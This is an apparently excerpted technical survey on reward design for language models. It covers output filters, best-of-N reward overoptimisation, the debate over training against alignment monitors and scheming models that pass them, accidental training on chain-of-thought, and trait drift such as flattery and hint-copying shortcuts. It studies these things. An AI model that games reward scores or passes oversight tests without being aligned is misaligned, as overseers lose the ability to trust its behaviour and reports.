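Most filters make mistakes. Let f be the false-alarm rate, the share of good answers the filter rejects, and m the miss rate, the share of bad answers it accepts. If a good answer is worth v and a bad one does harm h when a user sees it, the expected rewards are

good answer: (1 − f) · v − f · c

bad answer: −m · h − (1 − m) · c

Suppose v = 1, c = 0.2 and h = 10, and the model can also refuse by itself, with the same penalty as a rejection. It should then answer only if its chance of giving a good answer is above the threshold in the last column of the table.

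| Filter | Good answer | Bad answer | Answer if chance of a good answer exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | −10.00 | 89% |
| Perfect | 1.00 | −0.20 | 0% |
| 5% misses | 1.00 | −0.69 | 29% |
| 5% misses, 10% false alarms | 0.88 | −0.69 | 31% |

The first row is an instance of a rule that C. K. Chow published in 1970. *Audit-of-Understanding* (2025) explains that if the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and λ for abstaining, a model should abstain when its best answer has a probability of 1 − λ or less. Language-model tests can apply the same rule by stating a penalty for errors. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses three, and abstaining scores zero, guessing raises the expected score only when the model's confidence is above 75%, one of the thresholds that *Answer or Abstain* (2026) considers.

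With a perfect filter, the harm h from a bad answer drops out of the calculation, so the model loses nothing by attempting an answer. If the filter misses some bad answers, training has to penalise bad answers according to the harm they do when they get through.

False alarms lower the expected reward for good answers, some more than others. If the filter rejects one good answer 30% of the time and an equally good one 5% of the time, the second answer's expected reward is higher by 0.25 × (v + c), or 0.30. Training should favour it, provided it really is as good.

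The value v has to come from something other than the filter's decision. If training gave every accepted answer a reward of 1, a type of bad answer that the filter always misses would earn 1.00, while a good answer with a 10% risk of a false alarm would earn 0.88. Training would then move the policy towards bad answers that the filter misses.

A filter's error rates, f and m, are also not fixed. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle* (2025) found that input filters changed their verdict on about 14% of safe queries when the prompt also contained retrieved documents. Training the model changes the error rates too, because it changes which answers reach the filter.

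### What to leave to the filter

Suppose a model gives 100 bad answers, and the filter always catches the 95 obvious ones and always misses the five subtle ones, for a miss rate of 5%. With the values above, replacing the 95 obvious answers with refusals gains nothing, because a refusal scores the same as a block. Replacing the five subtle ones with refusals gains 5 × (10 − 0.2), or 49. Training that removed only the obvious answers would raise the miss rate to 100% without reducing the harm to users.

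This suggests leaving a task to the filter when its check is reliable and a rejected output can be replaced quickly. If a program can check an answer's format and the system can generate another answer in a fraction of a second, training for the format mainly saves computing time. That training is worth doing when the pass rate is low, as in the experiment by Kim and colleagues.

Training should duplicate the filter's work when a miss would be very harmful, when people will also use the model without the filter, or when the model can act before the check runs, for example by sending an email. If the model gives bad answers 2% of the time and the filter independently misses 5% of them, users see bad answers only 0.1% of the time. That figure would be much higher if the filter tended to miss the same kinds of bad answers that the model tends to give.

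Duplication can also add unnecessary refusals. In one configuration tested in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026), the filter blocked 24 harmless prompts and the model refused three more. The filter caused nearly all of these refusals, so making the model more willing to answer would have helped very little.

### Refusing, blocking and rewriting

A model that itself refuses a request can explain why and offer an alternative. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to do this. Each answer's reward is its helpfulness score multiplied by its safety score, both between 0 and 1. If we treat the safety score as the chance of passing a filter, this is the accept-or-reject objective with c = 0. A refusal can still earn a good reward, because clear reasons and safe alternatives raise its helpfulness score.

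Yuan and colleagues compared this method with refusal training by testing two otherwise matched models on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT traffic. The model trained with the new method was safer on requests that could serve either legitimate or harmful purposes, and about equally safe on clearly benign and clearly malicious ones. Its safe answers were also more helpful. The helpfulness score leaves out unsafe answers, so it would be misleading without the separate safety results.

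In *Choosing Where and How to Moderate*, Hu, Park and colleagues (2026) compared external filters at different points in a chat system. Annotators wrote 1,250 prompts, about half of them harmful, and GPT-4 or GPT-5.1 answered each one. Microsoft's Azure content filter checked the prompt, the response or both. In another setup, a small model rewrote flagged responses, and the filter checked the rewrites and blocked any that still failed. People judged all the outcomes in the table. A response counts as useful if the user sees it and it is both harmless and relevant.

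| Arrangement | Useful response shown | Harmful response shown | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 94.00% | 3.68% | 0% |
| Filter the prompt | 47.84% | 1.28% | 49.76% |
| Filter the response | 85.68% | 2.40% | 9.60% |
| Filter both | 45.84% | 0.96% | 52.08% |
| Filter the response and rewrite | 95.04% | 2.40% | 0.24% |

Each percentage is a share of all 1,250 prompts. Hu and colleagues use this measure because a system can lower the harm rate among the responses it shows just by blocking more.

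Filtering prompts worked poorly because the models had already learned to handle most harmful requests. Of the 618 harmful prompts, 581 received harmless responses, often relevant refusals that count as useful. A prompt filter discards these responses along with the harmful ones.

The best arrangement depends on how many useful responses a designer would give up to prevent one harmful response. Without rewriting, filtering responses is best if that number is between about 7 and 28, and filtering both prompts and responses is best above that. Filtering only prompts is never best on these figures. But the harm rates come from small counts (30 harmful responses with response filtering and 12 with both), and ordinary traffic contains far fewer harmful prompts. In a replay of 150,454 production inputs, filtering both blocked 0.149% and filtering responses blocked 0.114%.

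Of 120 flagged responses, the system sent 37 for a substantive rewrite and 83 for a refusal specific to the request. The filter passed 117 of the 120 replacements, and reviewers judged all 117 safe and relevant. Much of the gain therefore came from replacing a stock block message with a better refusal. Routing and rewriting took about half a second on average for each flagged response. The user also has to wait for the model to finish the original answer, because the filter cannot check it until then.

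Rewriting can't correct harmful responses that the filter misses. The filter passed 30 of the 46 harmful responses, a miss rate of 65%, and flagged 104 of the 1,204 harmless ones, a false-alarm rate of 9%. With the penalties used earlier, a model behind this filter should answer only when its chance of giving a good answer exceeds 85%, only slightly below the 89% threshold without a filter. The models had already avoided most harmful responses, so the ones that remained may have been unusually hard to detect.

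If the system replaces rejected outputs with rewrites worth w, the advantage of passing the filter falls from v + c to v − w. Training then pushes the model less strongly to avoid rejection, and it is better for the filter to reject any answer worth less than its rewrite. A designer should estimate w carefully, because rewrites can lose important content. Hu and colleagues found that some rewritten responses about self-harm left out crisis resources that the originals had included. In another case, the system replaced a safe, detailed rebuttal of a stereotype with a short refusal.

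They also optimised the rewriting prompts separately for each filter. On the public dataset ToxicChat, with a different filter, rewriting raised the share of useful responses from 92.6% to 96.0%. Passing the filter made up 60% of the score used to optimise the public prompts, relevance 30% and an independent harmlessness check 10%. They did not test whether prompts optimised for one filter work with another. For a new filter, they advise collecting the responses it flags, relabelling them, optimising the prompts again and repeating the whole evaluation. A developer who expects to replace the filter has a reason to keep such adjustments in the rewriting prompts, because changing the prompts doesn't require retraining the model.

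## Which signals to train on and which to keep for the selector

Most of the objectives described so far assume that the selector can recognise a good answer, but reward models often can't. A developer with a few imperfect signals of quality has to decide which to use in training, which to give the selector, and which to save for checking the result.

### How selection picks errors

An answer can score highly because it is good or because the score overrates it. The score in the two-stage example had an accuracy of 0.71, so its errors varied as much as quality did. With such a score, the highest score among eight answers is 2.01 standard deviations of quality above the mean. Only half of that lead comes from quality, and the rest is error.

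With normal errors, a larger N still improves quality, though only half as fast as it raises the score. Quality starts to fall when bad answers get the highest scores. This would happen, for example, if one answer in 500 had a flaw that always placed it above all unflawed answers in score, and these flawed answers were two units worse than average.

| Draws N | Chance of selecting a flawed answer | Quality of selected answer | Quality if the flaw didn't exist |
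|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.6% | 0.96 | 1.01 |
| 32 | 6.2% | 1.25 | 1.46 |
| 64 | 12% | 1.22 | 1.66 |
| 512 | 64% | −0.51 | 2.15 |

Judging selected answers by the same score that was used to select them won't reveal whether the score is flawed. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) notes that the best of N answers beats a single answer with probability N/(N + 1) when the same score is used for both selection and judging. For N = 8 that is 89%, even if the score is pure noise.

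*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) fitted curves to this effect for both best-of-N and reinforcement learning. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites a 2023 experiment in which best-of-N got worse beyond N = 16 when a quarter of the preference labels were wrong. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under common conditions, true quality switches between rising and falling at most once as selection gets stronger. So a developer can look for the best N by having people judge the selected answers at a few values of N.

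In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) measured best-of-N accuracy with a small Llama model. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy rose to a peak of 79.3% and then fell to 71.5% at N = 512. On BigBench-Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

Their remedy lowers the score of unusual answers. They train a second network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. Its predictions are worse on unusual answers, so they subtract its prediction error from the score. On GSM8K, accuracy then peaked at 82.6% and was still 81.1% at N = 512. On BigBench-Hard, combining the score with the penalty gave 11.0% at N = 512, but ranking on the penalty alone gave 22.1%. The reward model evidently made selection worse on those tasks, and the penalty could not fully make up for it.

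More preference data helps, but only slowly, as noted earlier. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* proves that M comparisons can't support a gain in true reward of more than

σ · √(2 · log(1 + 2pM))

where σ is the standard deviation of true reward and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Raising pM from 1,000 to 10,000 lifts this ceiling only from 3.9σ to 4.5σ. The ceiling applies however the developer uses the comparisons, so training on them and then selecting on them can't exceed it either. The proof treats the quality of each answer as independent of the rest, whereas a real reward model learns patterns that carry over to new answers. Still, it suggests why a signal from a new source may be worth more than a second use of an old one.

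### What training on the score leaves behind

Training a model on a score makes it produce more of the answers that the score overrates, before any selection. In the example above, suppose training multiplies the odds of a flawed answer by 150.

| | One answer | Best of 8 on the same score |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.2% flawed | 1.6% flawed |
| After training | 23% flawed | 88% flawed |

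Selection alone does little damage and training alone leaves most answers sound, but together they give the user a flawed answer almost every time. A selector that used a different score and ranked flawed answers last would return one only if all eight candidates were flawed, which would almost never happen.

This is the shared-error problem that WebGPT's developers suspected, and it depends on some errors being outliers. If quality and error are both normally distributed and training reaches the exact KL-penalised solution, the old score remains as useful as a new one of equal accuracy, as the two-stage calculation showed. A developer can tell which case applies by having people read the highest-scoring answers before and after training.

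### Win rate and expected reward

Two recent analyses of best-of-N with an imperfect score reach opposite verdicts because they measure success differently. Adam Block is an author of both.

In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) measure how far the expected true reward of the selected answers falls short of that of some better policy π\*. The shortfall depends on ε, the root-mean-square error of the score on answers from the reference model π₀, and on C, the average of π\*(y|x)/π₀(y|x) over answers drawn from π\*. C is large when the reference model rarely produces answers like those from π\*. They prove that no method can guarantee a shortfall much below √C · ε.

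The bound on best-of-N's shortfall has two parts. One shrinks roughly as C/N, because more draws make it more likely that a good answer is among the candidates. The other grows as √N · ε, where ε is the error in the score, because more draws also turn up more answers whose scores are far too high. Even with the best choice of N, the shortfall can be proportional to ε^(2/3) instead of ε. Leaving out constants, a score error of 0.001 then gives a shortfall of 0.01 instead of 0.001. However, best-of-N matches the optimal rate if no answer is vastly more likely under π\* than under the reference model.

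Huang and colleagues propose a replacement that accepts an answer with probability proportional to how far its score exceeds a threshold. A separate setting controls how conservative the method is, so its guarantee doesn't weaken as the number of draws grows.

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, measure win rate instead, the chance that the selected answer is truly better than a single answer from the reference model. They also replace the squared error with a pairwise error, ε_pw, which is roughly the chance that the score misjudges which of two reference answers is better. The shortfall in win rate is then at most a constant times

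N · ε_pw · log(1/ε_pw) + E_M

Here M is N/log(1/ε_pw), and E_M is the part of π\*'s probability that exceeds M times the reference model's. E_M measures how much of what π\* does is too rare in the reference model to turn up in the draws. Sriraman and Block prove that no method using the same samples and scores can do better by more than a logarithmic factor in general, so well-tuned best-of-N is close to optimal by this measure.

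The first term includes a factor of N because best-of-N can make any answer at most N times as likely, so it can multiply the chance of an error by at most N. At N = 64, a flaw found in one answer in 500 can appear in at most 12.8% of selected answers. In the table above, it appeared in 12%.

Win rate against the reference model and average value can rank policies in opposite orders. Suppose the true values of the reference model's answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One policy always gives an answer worth 0.8. Another gives an answer worth 0.95 nine times out of ten and one worth −10 the rest of the time. The second policy has a higher win rate (85.5% compared with 80%) but a lower average value (−0.145 compared with 0.8).

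Win rate measures how often an answer is better, and expected reward accounts for how much better it is. Sriraman and Block argue that win rate suits most open-ended tasks because reward models learn from comparisons, which show which of two answers is better but give little information about the size of the difference. They also observe that tuned best-of-N mostly performed well compared with the more complicated method in the experiments of Huang and colleagues. For answers that are simply right or wrong, the two measures are equivalent. When a rare answer could do serious harm, expected reward is safer, because win rate counts a disaster the same as any other loss.

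Neither result protects a developer who sets N too high. Sriraman and Block therefore suggest a variant that draws N answers and returns a random one from the best N/M, though the developer still has to choose M. With M = 10, the variant picks at random from the top tenth however large N is, so it never multiplies the chance of an error by more than about ten.

Both analyses measure the score's error on the outputs of the model that the selector draws from, and training on the score changes those outputs. In the flaw example, the flaw makes the score wrong on 0.4% of pairs before training and 36% after. At the higher error rate, the theorem of Sriraman and Block gives no useful guarantee for any N worth running, so an N that a developer tuned before training may be far too large afterwards.

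### The case for holding a test back

In a 2025 post that *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* summarises, Matt MacDermott argues that using a test to choose among finished models is fundamentally different from training models to pass it. His argument is about whole models, and about whether they are aligned, meaning that they pursue the goals their developers intended. It has three premises:

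1. The developer has a list of training ideas, and one in ten produces an aligned model.
2. A test is right 90% of the time: 90% of aligned models pass it and 90% of misaligned models fail.
3. The test is easy to satisfy. Any misaligned model that fails it is very close, in the space of possible weights, to a misaligned model that passes.

Suppose the developer trains the model with a penalty for failing the test, and the resulting model passes. MacDermott thinks it probably still has about a 10% chance of being aligned. By the third premise, a small change to the weights is enough to pass, and that change needn't make the model aligned. He acknowledges that this step isn't proven, because no one can be sure how a penalty alters the path that training takes.

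Now suppose the developer leaves the test out of training, discards any model that fails, and tries another idea at random until one passes. Out of 100 candidates, nine are aligned and pass, and nine are misaligned and pass, so a passing model has a 50% chance of being aligned. This does follow from the premises, and the third premise doesn't affect it because nothing has pushed the models towards passing.

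MacDermott compares this to looking for a French speaker by asking strangers to translate a phrase. The question works well if nobody expects it, but if a poster has announced a prize for the right translation, people who speak no French will look up the answer.

He admits that real validation isn't pure resampling. Developers use the scores of earlier runs to decide what to try next, and they usually want the highest score, not just a pass. That brings back some of the pressure, though he thinks it is much less than training creates.

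One objection is that aligned models may be far rarer than one in ten, and the tests far worse. If 1% of candidates are aligned and they are only twice as likely as the others to pass, a passing model has a 2% chance of being aligned. MacDermott accepts this arithmetic, but he was arguing only against the narrower claim that a developer who detects misalignment must either stop building AI or train against the detector, since the developer can also discard the model. He adds that several decent tests with independent errors could be as good as one excellent test. Starting from 1%, passing three tests as accurate as the one in his example would raise the probability that a model is aligned to 88%, while passing three of the weak ones would raise it only to 7.5%.

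### The case for training on it

A published response, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, rejects both the rule that developers should never train on such a test and the opposite rule. It starts from Bayes' theorem in the form of odds:

odds(aligned, given a pass) = odds(aligned) × P(pass | aligned) / P(pass | misaligned)

The fraction on the right is the test's likelihood ratio, which is 9 in MacDermott's example. Training on the test can change both factors. It usually lowers the likelihood ratio, because more misaligned models pass, but it may also raise the base odds that the model is aligned. Only the product matters, so an argument that considers the damage to the test but ignores the base odds is incomplete.

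The table compares holding the test back with two cases of training on it. Training has ruined the test to the same degree in both cases.

| | Aligned before the test | Aligned models that pass | Misaligned models that pass | Aligned, given a pass | Average runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the test back | 10% | 90% | 10% | 50% | 5.6 |
| Train on it, small benefit | 20% | 98% | 80% | 23% | 1.2 |
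| Train on it, large benefit | 60% | 98% | 80% | 65% | 1.1 |

When the test is this badly damaged, training on it is better than keeping it for the selector only if training raises the share of aligned models from 10% to more than 45%.

The response argues that the benefit could be large because a capable model may be able to pass a test without having the property it is meant to detect, while a weaker model early in training can't. Training on the test at that early stage might therefore instil the property, and the property might last. The response also denies that MacDermott's third premise settles what training will do. A misaligned model that fails the test may be close to a misaligned one that passes, but the direction of training also depends on which of the two the rest of the objective favours and on how far away the aligned models are. Ordinary training also already rewards many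 rough signs of good behaviour, so there is no untouched base rate to preserve.

Some tests would lower the base odds. The response gives the example of rewarding models for confessing to few mistakes. A mostly honest model with small faults would score worse on that test than a model that never admits to anything.

Neither post measures any of these quantities in a real model, and the disagreement depends on one that nobody knows, which is how much training on a given test raises the odds of alignment. MacDermott's calculation is the firmer of the two, but it only shows what a held-back test can achieve from a fixed base rate, and a developer who could raise the base rate would want to.

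*When should we train against a scheming monitor?* sets a stricter condition, for developers who fear hidden faults more than visible ones. It divides models into aligned ones, misaligned ones that a monitor catches, and misaligned ones that it misses. Removing the models that the monitor catches raises the shares of both other groups. In MacDermott's example, misaligned models that pass make up 9% of the candidates but half of the survivors. Training lowers the chance of a missed fault below its starting level only if it multiplies the ratio of aligned to missed models by at least

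1 + w/a

where a is the initial share of aligned models and w the share that the monitor catches. With 60% aligned, 30% caught and 10% missed, training has to improve the ratio by a factor of 1.5. The more faults the monitor finds, the higher the bar.

A commenter on that post objects that training on a monitor also makes it useless for measurement, and would train on one only if the developer has other monitors with unrelated errors. Another comment defends training on the flagged examples when failures are frequent and each one is minor, because the developer learns little from seeing the same failures again.

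### Correlated candidates and discarded runs

MacDermott's 50% figure also depends on each candidate being an independent draw. According to the response, this is doubtful because training ideas come from the same community, often from the same people, and the underlying problem may be easy or hard for all the candidates.

In the extreme case, either every idea works (probability 10%) or none does. If the first model passes, the chance that it is aligned is 50%, as before. But each failure now divides the odds for all remaining candidates by nine. A model that passes after one failure is aligned with probability 10%, and one that passes after two failures with probability 1.2%. A developer who keeps going until a model passes will always get a pass eventually, so the chance of alignment, averaged over all cases, is 10%, the same as without the test. The useful information is in the number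 of failures, which simple resampling ignores.

Keeping the test for selection can also be expensive. In the original example, only 18% of candidates pass, so the developer discards between four and five models on average before finding one that passes. A developer who can afford three runs has a 45% chance of getting at least one passing model. Training on the test makes a pass much more likely, which makes it both appealing and dangerous. As a cheaper option, the response recommends using a good test on small throwaway runs to learn which training ideas tend to fail, then dropping those ideas before the expensive run.

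### From selecting models to selecting outputs

The odds formula applies to any kind of candidate. If 10% of a model's answers to a prompt are good and a filter is right 90% of the time, redrawing until an answer passes gives a good one half the time. Discarding four or five answers costs very little compared with discarding four or five models, so the argument from cost mostly no longer applies.

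Errors are still correlated, perhaps more strongly, because all the answers to a prompt come from one model. If that model has misread the question, its answers may all be wrong in the same way, and redrawing without limit then ends with the selector accepting a wrong one. A system should cap the number of redraws and treat a long run of rejections as a reason to decline the question.

MacDermott's argument also fits a filter better than best-of-N. When a system accepts the first answer above a fixed threshold, the accepted answers have the same distribution however many draws it takes, and the likelihood ratio stays fixed. Best-of-N in effect raises the threshold as N grows, and the score may be much less reliable in that higher range. Sriraman and Block's variant is close to a filter that passes the top 1/M of answers, so it keeps the property MacDermott relies on.

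The largest difference is in the base rate. Nobody knows how much training on an alignment test improves alignment, but developers can measure how much training on a reward improves answers. The improvement is often substantial, and for GopherCite's single answers it was about ten points. So for everyday quality, the response's formula will often favour training on the main reward. Deciding what to do with the second and third signals is harder.

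### Three designs

Suppose a developer has two scores, A and B, and trains on A. After training, 23% of the model's answers in the flaw example have the flaw that A overrates. Suppose B also overrates it on 30% of prompts and ranks flawed answers last on the rest. The selector takes the best of eight answers.

| Design | Flawed answers delivered | What B reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Train on A, select on A | 88% | Nothing, because the developer doesn't use it |
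| Train on A, select on B | 26% | Little, because it did the selecting |
| Train on A, select on A, check with B | 88% | A flaw in 61% of delivered answers |

Using the same score for training and selection requires the fewest resources, but it is also the design most likely to fail. It makes sense when the score is close to exact, as with a thorough set of tests for a program, or when its errors are small and well behaved.

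Selecting on a second score gives the best answers here, but the benefit depends on how many errors the two scores share. If B shared A's blind spot on every prompt, the figure would be 88% again. A score from a different source, such as a program that looks up each citation, probably shares fewer errors with A than does a second reward model trained on the same comparisons. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* argues more generally that holding a signal out of training is a matter of degree, because a signal that fails in the same places as the training signal has in effect already been used. A developer can estimate the overlap by having people judge a sample of answers that both scores rate highly.

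Once B is used to select answers, its scores are no longer an unbiased estimate of the quality of the answers it picks. If its errors vary as much as quality does, half of the winner's apparent lead is error. B's scores on a random sample of answers, taken before selection, are still a fair check on the effect of training. To judge the delivered answers, the developer needs a third signal, which could be just a small, regular sample of careful human ratings.

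If the developer reserves B for checking, the delivered answers do not improve until the developer acts on the results. But B can expose a failure that A hides. If A's scores rise while B's stay flat, the developer has a reason to retrain or reduce N. This design suits faults that are rare, serious and hard to see. It is also easy to spoil, because B gradually becomes part of training if the developer retrains repeatedly until B's scores improve, or selects answers using B and later trains on them.

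A reserved signal can also leak into training by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes technical errors that exposed Claude models' written reasoning to a training signal. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses a similar error at OpenAI that involved 1.5% of the training episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

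For output quality, a developer can measure both factors in the odds formula before deciding whether to train on a signal. They train two small models, one with the signal and one without, and have people judge a few hundred answers from each. This gives each model's share of good answers and how often its good and bad answers pass the signal's check. Multiplying each model's odds of a good answer by its likelihood ratio shows which would deliver better answers after filtering. The comparison needs judges who can recognise the faults. If they can't, the developer can't tell whether training on the signal removed the faults or only made them pass the check, which is the strongest reason to keep that signal out of training.

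## Trait drift in trained language models

Trait drift is any change in a model's behaviour or internal properties that the reward did not target. For example, if polite answers tend to earn more reward than curt ones, the model becomes more polite, even though the reward never measures politeness. Training can change a signal in this way even when the developer keeps that signal out of training. The Price equation, an identity from evolutionary biology, applies to any training step. It is more general than the breeder's formula for correlated responses, which relies on heritabilities that a model doesn't have.

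### The Price equation for a training step

Let s(x, y) be a score for some trait of answer y to prompt x, such as 1 if the answer flatters the user and 0 if it doesn't. The trait level T is the average of s over the model's outputs. A training step multiplies the probability of each output by a weight

ω(x, y) = π_new(y|x) / π_old(y|x)

Averaged over the old policy's outputs, ω equals 1, because the new probabilities must also sum to one. An average over the new policy's outputs is the same as an average over the old policy's outputs with each one weighted by ω. If the step also changes the trait score of a given output by Δs, then

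ΔT = E[ω · (s + Δs)] − E[s] = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω · Δs]

The last step works because E[ω · s] − E[s] is the covariance of ω and s when ω averages 1. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) derive the equation in this form and call its two terms selection and transmission.

Suppose 20% of a model's answers flatter the user, and a training step multiplies the probability of each flattering answer by 1.5 and of every other answer by 0.875. The covariance between flattery and the multiplier is 0.2 × 1.5 − 0.2 = 0.10, so the share of flattering answers rises from 20% to 30%.

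The second term is zero for any trait that a reader could judge from the text alone. An invented citation is in the reply whichever version of the model wrote it, so Δs is zero. In breeding, the second term is usually large. The sheep in the earlier example exceeded the flock average by 6 kg but passed on only 2.4 kg, so selection contributed +6 and transmission −3.6. If a model learns only part of what the reward favours, this reduces the first term, not the second, because the weights ω stay closer to 1.

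The second term can matter for traits inside the model, such as how strongly a passage activates a particular internal feature. An update can change how the model represents a passage, which changes the trait score even though the text stays the same.

Training doesn't change which prompts arrive, so ω averages 1 on every prompt. As with best-of-N, only the covariance among answers to the same prompt counts, averaged over prompts.

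The Price equation holds for any training method. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, calls its various forms "simply notational descriptions for change". Frank also regresses the weights ω on several traits at once, which gives the equation's first term the same structure as the breeders' R = Gβ. As with the finches' bills, the regression slopes separate direct selection from correlation if the regression includes the relevant traits.

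### How fast a trait moves under a KL penalty

The Price equation describes drift using the weights ω, which depend on what training did. For exact KL-penalised training, the reward determines the weights. Write λ for 1/β, so that λ grows as the penalty weakens. The trained policy is proportional to π₀ · exp(λr), and the logarithm of an answer's probability changes with λ at a rate equal to its reward minus the average reward. Averaging the trait over all answers gives

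dT/dλ = Cov(s, r)

The covariance is again computed within prompts, under the policy at that value of λ. If trait and reward are jointly normal with correlation ρ, the covariance doesn't change with λ. Training that raises the reward by m standard deviations then shifts the trait by ρ · m standard deviations. A best-of-N step that raises the reward by the same amount shifts the trait equally far.

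For a trait that is either present or absent, the covariance is

Cov(s, r) = T · (1 − T) · (r₁ − r₀)

where r₁ and r₀ are the average rewards of answers with and without the trait. A trait that no answer has can't spread, however much reward it would earn.

The difference r₁ − r₀ can change sign during training. Suppose a model answers multiple-choice questions that come with a suggested answer. At first, 25% of its answers copy the suggestion, which is right 60% of the time. Another 5% come from solving the problem and are always right, and the remaining 70% are wrong. The table shows the result of exact training.

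| β | Copies the suggestion | Solves the problem | Average reward | Covariance of copying and reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 25% | 5% | 0.20 | +0.10 |
| 0.33 | 47% | 31% | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| 0.2 | 38% | 56% | 0.79 | −0.07 |
| 0.1 | 8% | 92% | 0.97 | −0.03 |

Copying almost doubles and then nearly disappears. A developer who measured the covariance before training would predict the early rise but not the later fall.

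### Following wrong hints

Soubki and colleagues measured drift in a simulation and in two language models. The simulation used 512 prompts with 16 possible answers each. Every answer had a hidden quality that determined its chance of reward, and a trait that correlated with quality but had no effect on the reward. Over 2,000 GRPO updates, the trait rose when it correlated positively with quality and fell when it correlated negatively. The summed covariances matched the change in the trait exactly, as they must when every probability is known. Estimates of the total change based on at least 64 sampled answers per update ended within about 0.005 of the true value, while smaller samples gave errors of up to 0.024.

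The first language-model experiment resembles the copying example. Soubki and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on four-option arithmetic questions such as (36 + 22) × 6. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. In five of the six conditions, each prompt included a hint, such as "My guess is B." The hints were right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the condition. The sixth condition had no hints. Each condition had three runs of 100 updates.

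To measure how much a model followed hints, the researchers asked it 512 questions twice, each time with a different wrong hint. They compared how often the model chose a wrong option when the hint suggested that option and when the hint suggested a different one. This measure is 0 for a model that ignores hints and 1 for one that always copies them.

| Accuracy of training hints | Runs that ended up following almost every wrong hint |
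|---|---|
| No hints, 10% or 25% | 0 of 9 |
| 50% | 1 of 3 |
| 75% | 2 of 3 |
| 90% | 2 of 3 |

Without hints, the models learned the arithmetic, answering 99% of the test questions correctly. In every condition, the change due to reweighting, as calculated with the Price equation and averaged over the three runs, differed from the directly measured change by less than 0.016.

The formula for a present-or-absent trait suggests why the conditions differed. Copying the hints spreads only while they are right more often than the model's other answers. Random guessing among four options is right 25% of the time, so hints that were right 10% or 25% of the time gave copying no advantage even over guessing. More accurate hints gave it an advantage until the model learned enough arithmetic to be right more often than they were. If the outcome depended on whether the model learned copying or arithmetic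 first, chance events early in training could explain why runs with the same settings ended so differently.

The reward function in this experiment didn't mention hints, but copying a good hint was itself a way to earn reward. The copying was therefore closer to a shortcut than to a trait that merely accompanies the selected one, like the floppy ears of the farm foxes. The experiment does show how such a shortcut can escape notice, since a model that copied every hint in the 90% condition would still have earned nine-tenths of the maximum reward.

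### Drift inside the model

In the second experiment, Soubki and colleagues tracked traits that have no obvious connection with the reward. They trained Qwen3.5-2B-Base on GSM8K for 20 updates in each of three runs. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, each responding to some pattern in the text. From 32,768 features in one layer, they tracked the five that correlated most positively with correct answers before training, the five that did so most negatively, and five with almost no correlation.

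They updated only the layers above the one they measured, so a given text always activated each feature by the same amount and the second term of the Price equation was zero. Features that had correlated positively with correctness generally became more active, and those that had correlated negatively became less active. For these ten features, the estimated changes at each update correlated with the measured changes at 0.98, with a regression slope of 1.02.

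These figures are less of a test than they seem, because the Price equation is an identity and the two sets of changes could differ only through sampling noise or numerical error. The experiment shows that 512 sampled answers per update are enough to measure this kind of drift, but it doesn't confirm a theory of why the features drifted.

Soubki and colleagues then repeated the experiment with updates to every layer, which allowed the second term to differ from zero. This term was on average 55% as large as the observed change for the five features with positive correlations, and 2% as large for the five with negative correlations. The two terms can also have opposite signs. Over the first three updates of one run, training favoured texts that activated one feature, which contributed +0.10, but the feature's response to any given text weakened, which contributed −0.15. These first estimates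 came from unevenly weighted samples, equivalent to only 6 to 12 independent answers out of 512. Fresh, unweighted samples gave the same signs in all three runs.

When a fixed internal feature is used to monitor bad behaviour, a falling reading can mean either that the behaviour has become rarer or that the model now represents it differently. Soubki and colleagues therefore recommend checking or recalibrating such measurements as training proceeds.

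### Why the equation doesn't forecast

Calculating ω requires the updated model, so the Price equation accounts for a change only after it has happened. The current covariance is a guide to the next small step, but that step changes both the policy and the covariance. In the internal-feature experiment, most of the drift happened in the first three to five updates, while accuracy on the training problems kept improving. Extrapolating the initial rate over all 20 updates would have greatly overestimated the total drift.

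A forecast also needs a rule for how the covariances change. Breeders often assume that the covariances stay roughly constant for a few generations. Soubki and colleagues leave finding a similar rule for model training to future work, and recommend measuring traits throughout training.

Some other features of training are easier to predict. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a single component of the weight change accounts for over 99% of the gain in reasoning performance and grows linearly during training. Extrapolating this component from an early part of the run preserved more than 96% of the performance and made training up to 2.5 times faster. A developer could sample answers from the extrapolated model and measure their traits before training finishes. But even if the extrapolated model is as accurate as the fully trained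 one, its answers may have different traits, especially rare ones that hardly affect the reward.

### Drift on prompts outside the training set

The rule that a trait moves with its covariance with the reward applies only to prompts used in training. Behaviour on other prompts also changes, because the model uses the same weights for all of them, but no covariance with the training reward predicts that change. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) tested how far training can change behaviour beyond the training prompts.

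Researchers at OpenAI built a set of synthetic conversations that rewarded 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, in 12 subject areas. One model received these conversations as 5% of its reinforcement-learning data. A baseline model trained with the same amount of computation received only the standard data. The first model did better on 44 of 53 separately built evaluations of alignment, safety and health, and its average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After correction for multiple tests, 30 improvements and three declines were significant.

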